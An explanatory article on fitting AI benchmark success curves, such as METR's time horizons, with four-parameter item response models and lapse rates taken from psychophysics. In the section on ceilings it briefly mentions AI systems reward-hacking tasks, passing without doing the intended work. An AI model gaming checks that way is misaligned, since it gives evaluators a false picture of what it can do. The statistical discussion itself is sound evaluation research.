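# Upper-asymptote and monotone item response models for AI benchmark success curves

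## Success curves, time horizons and item response models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI systems. The simplest result is the percentage of tasks a system solves. A success curve is more informative because it gives the probability that a system solves a task as a function of the task's difficulty, often expressed as the time a skilled human needs. This probability falls as tasks get longer, and the curve shows the task length at which the system succeeds 50%, 80% or 99% of the time.

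Evaluators usually fit the success curve with a logistic function, which has two adjustable parameters and a fixed shape. The success rate it predicts always approaches 100% as tasks get easier. Real success rates often stay below that, because AI systems fail some trivial tasks and faulty graders mark correct work wrong. Upper-asymptote models let the curve level off at a lower value, such as 98%. Monotone models drop the logistic shape and require only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get harder. Both kinds of model are older than AI benchmarks and have roots in psychological testing and the study of vision.

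### How METR draws a success curve

The best-known success curves in AI come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that measures how much work AI systems can do unaided. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR's time-horizon method starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. They include short tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a human three seconds, and long ones, such as writing custom GPU code that makes a financial testing tool 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody attempted or finished a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length.

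METR released the Time Horizon 1.1 task suite in January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, with expert-set lengths for 29% of the tasks. METR divides the suite into 66 single-step tasks of a few seconds each, 157 tasks from a broader software collection called HCAST, and five day-long machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of those have a measured human time. In November 2026, METR published new results on far longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian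 used the older 228 tasks, as did METR when it compared alternative curves.

Each AI system usually attempts each task six or eight times, and each run ends in a pass or a fail. Where a task yields a graded score, METR picks a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything above it as a pass. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas a standard fit that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%. Eight runs at one task therefore provide much less information than one run at each of eight tasks. A 50% success rate can also be an average over some tasks that a system always passes and others that it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded every time on about a third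 of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To these results METR fits the logistic curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time and p(t) the probability of success. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, since the expression equals one half when t = h. The parameter β is the slope. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so every doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β. With β = 1, doubling the length halves the odds; with a larger β the curve falls more steeply.

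For each AI system separately, METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task gets a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, which means that a family of 16 tasks counts for as much as four unrelated ones. To get the horizon at any other success rate q, one sets p(t) equal to q and solves for the time:

t_q = h(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

At q = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the formula gives h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore determines the slope β. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses this ratio as a check, since β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

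Once h and β are estimated, the formula gives a horizon for every success rate, including rates for which the data provide little evidence. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

### Item response theory, one parameter at a time

Kwa and colleagues adapted their curve from item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models from educational and psychological testing. An IRT model estimates each respondent's ability and the properties of each question, or item, from one table of right and wrong answers. Let θ be a respondent's ability and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) be the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1.

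The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each item only a difficulty b:

P(θ) = σ(θ − b)

A respondent whose ability equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. The items' curves are equally steep and differ only in how far left or right they lie.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a:

P(θ) = σ(a(θ − b))

The higher an item's a, the more sharply it separates respondents whose ability is just below b from those just above it.

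Multiple-choice tests call for a third parameter, because someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The three-parameter model therefore starts the curve at a lower asymptote c instead of at zero:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The four-parameter logistic model (4PL) frees the other end as well, with an upper asymptote d:

P(θ) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

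If d is 0.95, even the most able respondents miss the item one time in 20. Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model, and also setting c = 0 gives the two-parameter model.

### From item curves to system curves

METR's formula is a two-parameter logistic with the roles of respondents and items swapped. In a school test, each item has its own curve, plotted against people's ability, and a, b, c and d all describe the item. METR draws one curve for each AI system, plotted against task length.

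Kwa and colleagues set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time, whereas an IRT model would estimate it from the answers. Ability then becomes the logarithm of h, so it can be expressed in minutes and hours instead of arbitrary units. They also fit one slope per AI system instead of one per task. With these changes, a system's horizon does not depend on which other systems METR tested, and there are far fewer slopes to estimate because there are far fewer systems than tasks. They left the lower asymptote at zero even though some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice, a simplification that affects only the very weak GPT-2 and GPT-3.

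The swap changes what a ceiling means. In a 4PL fitted to a school test, d is how often the ablest students get a particular question right. A ceiling on METR's curve would be one AI system's average success rate on the easiest tasks. If a three-second task has a wrong answer key, a 4PL can fit a very low upper asymptote to that task alone. In METR's model, the same error lowers the short-task end of every system's curve, and a reader can't tell from any one curve which task caused it.

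Treating difficulty as known is also a strong assumption. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Human time is also only a stand-in for difficulty. The curve describes an average over different tasks that take people equally long, some easy for an AI system and some hopeless. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that horizon data never include the same task at two lengths, so the curve cannot show how success would change if a given task grew longer.

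### Three things called a ceiling

People who work with benchmarks use "ceiling" for at least three problems, and they call for different remedies.

Label noise comes from flaws in the task, such as a wrong answer key, a broken grader, or instructions so unclear that good work fails. When METR built Time Horizon 1.1, it dropped 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. METR says the usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a system could pass without doing the intended work. Reward hacking is label noise in the other direction, because bad work is counted as success.

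A slip occurs when an AI system, through its own error, fails a task that is well within its ability. METR observes that AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures can considerably distort the fitted curve.

A suite limit is a shortage of hard tasks. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. People usually mean this kind of shortage when they say that a benchmark has saturated or hit its ceiling. It affects the long end of the success curve, whereas an upper asymptote concerns the short end, so a ceiling parameter cannot make up for missing long tasks.

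Label noise and slips can look identical on a plot. If one of 50 easy tasks has a wrong answer key, a flawless AI system scores 98%. A system that slips at random on one run in 50 also scores 98% on 50 tasks with correct keys. Correcting the wrong key raises the flawless system's score to 100%, but the second system will still fail one run in 50 wherever people use it.

An estimate of reliability should therefore exclude errors caused by wrong answer keys but include the system's own slips. Someone who wants to hand work to an AI system needs to know how often it will fail at work it is able to do. Wrong keys exist only in the benchmark, and leaving them in makes the system look worse than it is. Users will encounter the slips, so an evaluator who removes them or dismisses them as noise overstates the system's reliability. A ceiling fitted to one system's curve combines both kinds of error.

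Looking at which tasks fail helps separate label noise from slips. If a task's answer key is wrong, every competent system should fail it on nearly every run, while slips should be scattered. This is not conclusive, because a task may be harder for AI systems than its human time suggests. In a side experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues asked AI systems to write simple comments across ten Python files, which took the code's maintainers less than five minutes. The systems failed all 30 runs. A contractor new to the code needed more than an hour and a half, so the most likely explanation is that the five-minute figure understates the task's difficulty, in which case the failures would be neither label noise nor slips.

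### A 12-hour horizon, worked through

For example, an AI system might have a 50% horizon of 12 hours (720 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These figures are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. METR reports a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and a noise-adjusted 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. The adjusted figure is 9% above the unadjusted one, which must therefore be about 70 minutes.

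The two horizons determine the slope. Since 70/720 = (1/4)^(1/β), the exponent 1/β is ln(720/70)/ln 4, or about 1.68, and β is about 0.59. The 99% horizon is then 720 × (1/99)^1.68 minutes, or roughly 19 seconds. On this curve, the system completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours but reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than 20 seconds.

Now let the curve top out at 98%:

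p(t) = 0.98 / (1 + (t/k)^β)

Here k is the task length at which success falls to half the ceiling, 49%, so it is not exactly the 50% horizon. Solving for the task length at success rate q gives t_q = k(0.98/q − 1)^(1/β). For q = 0.99 the bracket is negative, so the system does not reach 99% success at any task length.

The two curves can still agree closely elsewhere. With k at about 12.8 hours and β at about 0.62, the curve with the 98% ceiling passes through the same 50% and 80% points as the standard one:

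| Success rate | Horizon, ceiling at 100% | Horizon, ceiling at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 97% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 99% | 19 seconds | none |

On one-minute tasks, the standard curve predicts 98.0% success and the other predicts 96.5%, a difference of about three failures per 200 runs. One wrong answer key among the suite's 66 shortest tasks would produce a difference of about the same size.

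## Careless errors on school tests and the four-parameter model

Educational testers dealt with careless errors long before anyone drew success curves for AI systems. A strong student occasionally misreads an easy question or marks the wrong box. The three-parameter model allows for a weak student's lucky guess, but its curves still rise to 100%, so it gives a strong student almost no chance of missing an easy question.

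Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, lowered the ceiling of the three-parameter model's curve to just below 1, which turned it into the 4PL, and compared the two models on four data sets. According to Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, thousands of students had taken the four exams, and Barton and Lord re-estimated their scores with the ceiling at 0.99 and at 0.98.

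The likelihood, the probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed answers, rose in only two of the four data sets. The students' ability estimates generally stayed the same. Barton and Lord concluded that the changes were too small to matter in practice.

Part of this result is explained by Barton and Lord's design, which gave every item in a test the same ceiling and fixed its value in advance, as Meng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Marginalized Maximum a Posteriori Estimation for the 4-Parameter Logistic Model*. A preset ceiling can lower the maximum likelihood, whereas a freely estimated one can't, because the fit can always return to a ceiling of 1. The two failures are therefore evidence that slips were rare on those exams. But a shared ceiling can't identify one bad question. If one item has a wrong answer key and the rest are sound, a ceiling of 98% is far too high for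 that item and slightly too low for the others.

Jian and colleagues write that Hambleton and Swaminathan repeated the negative judgment in 1985, and that research on the 4PL then stagnated for a quarter-century.

### How hard one wrong answer pulls

Maximum-likelihood scoring takes the items' parameters as known and picks the ability θ that makes a student's answers most probable. For a single item, the logarithm of the likelihood is

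u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a right answer and u is 1 if the student got the item right and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to θ measures how strongly the answer pulls the ability estimate up or down. The estimate comes to rest where the pulls of all the answers add up to zero. A wrong answer contributes −P′/(1 − P), where P′ is the slope of the item's curve at θ.

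In the two-parameter model, P = σ(x) with x = a(θ − b). The quantity x is the gap between the student's ability and the item's difficulty, in units called logits. The slope P′ equals aP(1 − P), so the factor 1 − P cancels and the pull of a wrong answer is simply

−aP

If the discrimination a is 1 and the item's difficulty is 5 logits below the student's ability, P is 0.993. The wrong answer then pulls the ability estimate down with a force of about 0.99, and an even easier item brings the force closer to 1. A right answer pulls the estimate up with a force of a(1 − P), which is only 0.0067. The student would need 148 right answers to equally easy items to cancel one slip.

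A guessing parameter does nothing about this. It shrinks both P′ and 1 − P by the factor 1 − c, so their ratio stays the same and a slip costs exactly as much in the three-parameter model. An upper asymptote d does change the ratio. With no guessing, P = dσ(x) and the pull of a wrong answer becomes

−a dσ(x)(1 − σ(x)) / (1 − dσ(x))

As the item gets easier, the numerator shrinks towards zero, but the denominator never falls below 1 − d. With d = 0.98 and an item 5 logits too easy, the numerator is 0.0065 and the denominator is 0.0266, so the pull is about 0.25. At 8 logits, the pull falls to about 0.02.

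| How far the item is below the student's ability | Downward pull of a miss, ceiling at 100% | Downward pull of a miss, ceiling at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 logits | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3 logits | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 5 logits | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 8 logits | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With the 98% ceiling, the pull peaks at 0.75 when the item is about 2 logits too easy and then fades. Meng and colleagues' description of the 4PL shows why. A student is either capable of an item, with probability σ(x), or not. A capable student answers correctly with probability d, and an incapable one guesses correctly with probability c. A student 5 logits above an item has a 0.7% chance of being incapable of it and a 2% chance of being capable but slipping. A miss is therefore three times as likely to come from a slip as from inability, so the model discounts it by about three-quarters.

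The table also suggests why Barton and Lord found that scores changed so little. Most misses are on items near the student's own level, and a ceiling of 98% barely changes how much those misses lower the score. Only a student who misses a very easy item gains much. Adding the ceiling can therefore leave nearly all scores the same, even if a few students' scores are badly wrong without it.

Jian and colleagues work through a ten-item example with difficulties from −4 to 4. The five easiest items have a discrimination of 1 and the others 0.8. For the three- and four-parameter models they set the guessing rate at 0.2, and for the 4PL they set the ceiling at 0.95. These are some of the resulting ability estimates:

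| Items answered correctly | Two-parameter | Three-parameter | Four-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five easiest | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| The same, except one of difficulty 0 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| The same, except one of difficulty −2 | −0.76 | −1.44 | −1.82 |
| The same, except one of difficulty −4 | −0.76 | −1.64 | −0.19 |

The two-parameter estimate is the same whichever of the five items the student misses, because changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers the sum of the pulls by a, however hard the item is. Under the three-parameter model, the student who misses the easiest item gets the lowest estimate, because the model allows for lucky guesses on the harder items but not for a careless miss on the easiest. The 4PL gives this student almost the same estimate as one who got all five right.

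The 4PL also has drawbacks. It gives a lower ability estimate than either simpler model when a student misses the item of difficulty −2. Even the estimate for the student with no surprising answers drops from 0.06 to −0.13, mostly because of the guessing parameter. Jian and colleagues object to both larger models because they change the scores of people who neither guessed nor slipped. They propose using the guessing parameter only for items that look far too hard for the student, and a ceiling between 0.97 and 1 only where careless errors appear. This requires deciding who was careless, and they acknowledge that the slip rate is hard to determine on a real test.

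An older alternative, Mislevy and Bock's Biweight method of 1982, discounts surprising answers instead of explaining them. It gives each answer a weight that shrinks as the item's difficulty moves away from the student's ability and reaches zero at 4 logits. In the ten-item example, it scores the student who missed the easiest item at 0.05, the same as the student who got all five right. The method makes the ability estimate more robust but doesn't estimate how often students slip. Judging whether an AI system is 99% reliable depends on that slip rate, so the method would discard the evidence that matters most.

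### Early mistakes in adaptive tests

Slips matter most in a computerized adaptive test, which chooses each question to suit the current estimate of the student's ability. A student who gets the first questions wrong is given easier ones. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* notes that students in such tests cannot revise earlier answers, so one early error can lead to a series of badly chosen questions.

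Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, examined what happens to able students who start badly. According to Jian and colleagues, these students missed the first two items. Their estimated ability fell, then climbed steadily until the test ended, which suggests that it would have kept rising with more questions. Even a 45-item test could considerably underestimate their ability. Weak students who began with lucky guesses had much less biased scores.

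This asymmetry comes from the likelihood. In a three-parameter model with a guessing rate of 0.2 and a discrimination of 1, a lucky guess on an item 5 logits too hard pulls the estimate up by only 0.03, while a slip on an item 5 logits too easy pulls it down by 0.99. The lower asymptote limits the effect of lucky guesses but not of slips.

Recovery is slow because a right answer to an easy question raises the estimate only slightly. If a student's true ability is 3 and the early questions have a difficulty of 0, then, ignoring guessing, it takes about 20 right answers at that difficulty to offset one miss at an estimate of 3. Harder questions would offset it sooner, but the student doesn't get them until the estimate has risen. Capping the probability of a right answer at 98% reduces the number only from 20 to 14. The cap helps more when items discriminate sharply, because the same difference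 in ability then amounts to more logits.

Rulison and Loken found that using the 4PL with a less informative prior reduced the bias in ability estimates for able students who started poorly. A prior is a distribution of plausible values that the analyst supplies before seeing the answers, and a strong prior centred on average ability would also slow the estimate's recovery after early mistakes. Because both the model and the prior changed, the improvement cannot be attributed to the ceiling alone. The 4PL also did slightly better than an adaptive test that opens with less discriminating items, which is another way to limit the effect of an early mistake.

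Jian and colleagues also report an objection by Green, who argued in 2011 that very proficient people rarely miss questions of medium difficulty and that the supposed bias came from selective analysis of the data. Green may well be right about averages, since a rare slip hardly affects the mean score of all able students. But Rulison and Loken were interested in the students who did slip, for whom the error is large. Benchmark results are closer to the case of those individual students, because each AI system gets its own published score and readers compare systems one by one.

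### Ceilings in personality and behaviour questionnaires

Jian and colleagues credit a 2003 paper by Reise and Waller on psychopathology questionnaires with reviving interest in the 4PL. In these questionnaires, the "ability" is the strength of a trait, and a "right" answer means admitting to a symptom. People with a strong trait may still be reluctant to admit to some symptoms, so the curves for those items can level off well below 100% even when nobody is careless. The upper asymptote measures how often people fail to give the expected answer, whatever the reason.

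In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model* (2010), Loken and Rulison generated data from a 4PL and fitted models with two, three and four parameters. The scores from the different models correlated almost perfectly, which agrees with Barton and Lord's finding. But when the fitted model was wrong, the confidence intervals for people at the high and low ends of the scale contained the true value less often than they should. The simpler models were therefore adequate for ranking respondents, but not for estimating the uncertainty of a top score. Loken and Rulison also applied the 4PL to a widely used delinquency scale and found that it gave new insight into the scale's properties.

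*Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model* (Culpepper, 2015) developed a Bayesian version of the four-parameter model (4PL) that replaces the logistic curve with the very similar cumulative normal curve. Culpepper's simulations supported uniform priors on both asymptotes, which treat all allowed values as equally plausible beforehand, whereas earlier work had used more informative priors. He then fitted the model to 7,491 adolescents' answers to a bullying scale from the 2005–2006 Health Behavior in School-Aged Children study and concluded that the 4PL is worth using to estimate both asymptotes in large surveys.

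### Thousands of respondents for one ceiling

Culpepper's sample was large, and the 4PL generally needs samples of that size. Waller and Feuerstahler (2017), in *Bayesian modal estimation of the four-parameter item response model*, found that estimating item parameters accurately took at least 5,000 respondents, though about 1,000 were enough to estimate respondents' abilities accurately. Meng and colleagues, who compared their estimation method with Waller and Feuerstahler's, ran simulations with 20 items and 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 respondents.

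The numbers are this high because only respondents whose ability is far above an item's difficulty provide any information about its ceiling, and there are few of them. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, only about two people in 1,000 have a chance of success within 5% of the ceiling. Lowering the difficulty to −2 raises that number to about 170, while doubling the discrimination of the original item raises it to about 70. If the ceiling were 98%, even those 70 people would make only one or two slips in total.

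Adding items to the test does not help. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) demonstrates this for the lower asymptote in a related logistic model whose ability scale has a true zero. Increasing the test from 4 to 40 items left the estimate just as dependent on its prior, while increasing the sample from 1,000 to 64,000 respondents cut a measure of this dependence from 0.310 to 0.033. Each item has its own lower asymptote, and only the weakest respondents provide information about it. For items that more than about 90% of people get right, the paper therefore recommends fixing the lower asymptote at one over the number of answer options, or using the two-parameter model, instead of estimating it.

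The same reasoning applies to upper asymptotes, except that the information comes from the ablest respondents instead of the weakest. If few respondents find an item easy, there is little data for estimating its ceiling. On METR's success curves, each AI system would have its own ceiling, so testing the system on more easy tasks would provide more information about it, but testing other systems would provide none. An evaluator who wants a separate ceiling for every benchmark item has the same problem as the school tester, with far fewer respondents.

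### Different ceilings, identical answers

If two different sets of parameters predict exactly the same answers, the data cannot identify the parameters, however large the sample. Every item response model has some harmless cases of this. Adding 1 to all abilities and difficulties changes no probability, and neither does stretching the scale while shrinking the discriminations to match. Analysts resolve both cases by choosing an origin and a unit, but that does not resolve the identification problem that asymptotes create.

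A fixed-effects model gives each respondent a separate ability parameter. A random-effects model treats the respondents as a sample from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it when estimating the item parameters. *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2014) presents a theorem that the data do not identify the item parameters of the fixed-effects three-parameter model. The parameters then have no empirical interpretation, and no method can estimate them consistently and without bias. A 2015 erratum corrects the part of the theorem that covers tests of at least three items where the analyst fixes all the parameters of one item. In that case, the data do identify the respondents' abilities.

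Some algebra shows how the problem arises with an upper asymptote. Take items with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, and write A = e^θ for a respondent's ability and B = e^b for an item's difficulty. The probability of a right answer is then

P = dA / (A + B)

Now choose a small number k and change all the parameters together:

1/A′ = 1/A + k, B′ = B/(1 − kB), d′ = d/(1 − kB)

Substituting the new values into the formula gives exactly the old P for every respondent and item. The only restriction is that no new ceiling may exceed 1.

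For example, suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a ceiling of 90%, and k is 0.1. The item's ceiling becomes 100% and its difficulty 0.11. Student abilities of 0, 2 and 3 become −0.10, 1.45 and 1.90, but the chances of answering correctly are still 45%, 79% and 86%. Under the original values, even the best students slip on this item one time in ten, while under the new values nobody slips and the best students are less able than they seemed. Testing more students could not show which interpretation is true.

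The two accounts differ in how ability is distributed. The change compresses the top of the scale, and with k = 0.1 nobody's ability can be higher than 2.3. If the analyst assumes that abilities are normally distributed, only one account can meet that assumption, and the model returns a definite slip rate. But that rate depends on the assumption, which the analyst cannot verify from the answers alone.

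In *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024) derive transformations of this kind for three- and four-parameter models in general. They start from knowledge space theory, which describes each person by the set of items they have mastered and adds probabilities for lucky guesses and careless errors. Item response theory usually assumes that a person's answers to different items are independent once ability is known. In knowledge space theory, this means that every set of mastered items can occur, so adding an item to someone's set or removing one always produces another permissible set. An analyst can therefore explain a wrong answer as either a lack of mastery or a slip, and can shift probability between these explanations without changing the predicted answers.

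Noventa and colleagues conclude that the 4PL has two separate identification problems: a trade-off between the asymptotes and the rest of the curve, and the familiar choice of origin and unit in the underlying two-parameter model. If the curve must keep its mathematical form, the alternative parameter values require a different distribution of ability. Two analysts could then agree on every predicted probability and still draw different conclusions about the respondents. Maris and Bechger had made a similar point in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009), where two researchers with very different assumptions end up with a Rasch model and a three-parameter model that fit the same data equally well.

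Parameters can be nearly impossible to estimate in practice even when the data identify them in principle. Noventa and colleagues cite Mislevy's 1986 observation that different combinations of discrimination, difficulty and guessing can produce almost the same curve over the range of the respondents' abilities. The likelihood is then nearly flat, and small chance variations in the data can change the estimates greatly. The two nearly matching curves for a 12-hour horizon showed the same problem. In that case, however, task lengths come from human times, so an evaluator cannot shift abilities and difficulties together to hide a change in the ceiling.

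### Restrictions that make the parameters identifiable

One remedy is to fix some of the parameters in advance. *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* studies a one-parameter model with guessing that leaves the distribution of ability unspecified. Fixing one item's difficulty and one item's guessing rate at zero is enough to identify the parameters of all the other items. The distribution of ability remains unidentified unless the test has infinitely many items and the analyst adds further restrictions.

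The algebra for the upper asymptote is similar. If the analyst knows one item's ceiling and has fixed the origin of the scale, only one value of k is possible, and that value determines the other ceilings. Carefully checking a benchmark item's answer key would not quite establish its ceiling, because the check rules out label noise but not slips by the AI systems.

Kern and Culpepper (2020), in *A Restricted Four-Parameter IRT Model*, put a restriction on pairs of items instead. They borrowed it from the DINA model, which educational researchers use to diagnose which skills a student has. In DINA, a student who has all the skills an item needs answers it correctly unless they slip, and any other student can only guess. Meng and colleagues note that the 4PL has the same structure, with "capable of the item" in place of "has the skills".

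*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) shows when a DINA test identifies its parameters. The Q-matrix is the table that lists which skills each item requires. One case in the proof is a test in which every skill has two items that require only that skill. These pairs are useful because a student who has the skill should pass both items, so passing only one suggests a slip or a guess.

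Kern and Culpepper's Dyad model sorts the items into pairs, or dyads, and imposes equality constraints within each pair. The pairs are estimated from the answers, so the analyst does not have to know them beforehand. Kern and Culpepper give conditions for strict identification, which holds for all parameter values, and for generic identification, which allows exceptions for a negligible set of values. In their simulations, the model recovered its parameters accurately. Requiring such pairs is demanding in practice, though, because real tests may not contain them. A benchmark designer could create them by including two versions of each task that need the same skills.

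### How much of an estimated ceiling comes from the prior

Most analysts who fit a 4PL use priors rather than restructure the test. Priors help because maximum-likelihood estimation without them can be unstable and produce wildly implausible values. Sheng (2015), in *Bayesian estimation of the four-parameter IRT model using Gibbs sampling*, finds that Gibbs sampling is straightforward, but that the slope and intercept priors must be chosen more carefully for the 4PL than for simpler models.

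Meng and colleagues' algorithm makes it possible to see exactly how much a prior contributes. At each step it estimates how many respondents are capable of an item, N, and how many of those answered correctly, R. With a beta prior, a common distribution for probabilities that has two shape parameters s and t, the new estimate of the ceiling is

d = (R + s − 1) / (N + s + t − 2)

The prior acts like s − 1 additional capable respondents who answered correctly and t − 1 who slipped. With s = 99 and t = 3, it adds 98 correct answers and two slips. If 50 capable respondents take the item and five of them slip, the estimate is 95.3%, although only 90% of them answered correctly. With 5,000 capable respondents and the same slip rate, the prior hardly matters and the estimate is 90.2%.

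Adding respondents does not solve the identification problem, however. The algorithm estimates N, the number of capable respondents, from their answers and the assumed distribution of ability. If that distribution is wrong, N can be wrong too, and a larger sample only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A prior on the ceiling selects one of several explanations that fit equally well, but the answers provide no evidence that it is the right one. Refitting the model with different ceiling priors and ability distributions is a useful check, because an estimated ceiling that changes substantially depends on these assumptions.

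A uniform prior between 0 and 1 also isn't neutral when reliability is high, because it gives ceilings above 98% only a 2% probability. If 50 respondents who are certainly capable of an item all answer it correctly, the most probable ceiling under this prior is 100%, but the posterior mean is 98.1%.

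## Lapses in vision experiments: estimating a ceiling when difficulty is known

School testers estimate ability and difficulty from the same answers, so they can mistake a difference in the ceiling for a difference in the ability scale. Vision scientists avoid this problem because they set the difficulty themselves. In a typical experiment, one observer looks for a faint pattern hundreds of times at several contrasts, and the experimenter counts the correct responses at each contrast. An AI success curve has the same structure, with one system, many attempts and a difficulty determined independently of the results.

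The curve that relates performance to stimulus strength is called the psychometric function:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x; α, β)

Here x is the intensity of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, whose position depends on the threshold α and steepness on β. The guess rate γ is the lower asymptote. If the observer has to say which of two displays contained the pattern, γ is 0.5. The lapse rate λ is the rate of slips unrelated to the stimulus, such as blinking or pressing the wrong button. Performance can't rise above 1 − λ, however strong the stimulus.

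| Vision experiment | AI success curve |
|---|---|
| Observer | AI system |
| Stimulus intensity x | Task length, reversed: −ln t |
| Threshold α | −ln k, where k is the task length at half the ceiling |
| Slope β | Slope β |
| Guess rate γ | 0 for most tasks |
| Lapse rate λ | 1 minus the ceiling |

With these substitutions and a logistic F, the psychometric function becomes (1 − λ)/(1 + (t/k)^β), which is the success curve with a ceiling. Ordinary logistic regression can't fit this curve. *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method fixes the asymptotes at 0 and 1, so a lapse rate requires a nonlinear model.

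Knowing the difficulty solves the hardest part of the identification problem. *Parameter estimation in generalised logistic model with application to DIF detection* (Hladká, Martinková and Brabec, 2023) studies a four-parameter curve plotted against an observed trait instead of a latent one. Under standard regularity conditions, the estimates of all four parameters approach the true values as the sample grows. But getting close may take an enormous sample, depending on where the trials fall on the curve.

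### One blink in 300 trials

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in the first part of *The psychometric function*, show how badly a single lapse can affect a fitted curve. Their hypothetical observer completes six blocks of trials, choosing between two displays on each trial. After 299 trials, the observer has made no errors at the highest intensity, and the best-fitting curve has a slope of 1.045 at its threshold. On the last trial, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers performance in the highest-intensity block from 100% to 98%.

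If the analyst keeps the lapse rate at zero, the slope falls to 0.560, because a curve that must still reach 100% can only make the error more likely by being flatter overall. If the lapse rate is allowed to vary, it is estimated at 1.4% and the slope hardly changes, at 1.062.

Wichmann and Hill then tested whether this happens in ordinary experiments. They simulated an observer with a known threshold and slope and a lapse rate between 0 and 5%. They placed the six stimulus levels in seven patterns, some clustered around the threshold and others reaching well into the easy range, and ran 20 to 160 trials at each level. When fitting each of the 672,000 simulated data sets, they either fixed the lapse rate at zero or let it vary between 0 and 6%. They chose the upper limit because they believed trained observers should not lapse more often than that, and they write that any who do need to be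 encouraged or replaced.

With the lapse rate fixed at zero, the slope estimates were up to 30% too low, and the threshold estimates were off by as much as 8% of the stimulus range. The bias was worst when some stimuli were easy enough for F to exceed 90%. With more data, the bias stayed about the same size while the confidence intervals shrank around the wrong value, and with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

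Letting the lapse rate vary removed nearly all the bias when there were 480 or more trials. With only 120 trials, it gave slope estimates that were slightly too high, and fixing the rate at zero made them no worse if the observer lapsed on no more than 2% of trials.

An analyst could instead fix the lapse rate at a small positive value, as METR did with a 99.5% ceiling in one of its alternative fits. Wichmann and Hill found that this works only if the true rate is within about one percentage point of the chosen value. Wichmann's own fits to real data gave rates from 0 to 5% even for a single observer, so no fixed value would have suited all of them. Analysts still fix the rate because it leaves one fewer parameter to estimate. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) fixed it at 1.75% while their simulated observers lapsed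 at rates from 0.5% to 3.5%, and they acknowledge that this biased some of the fits.

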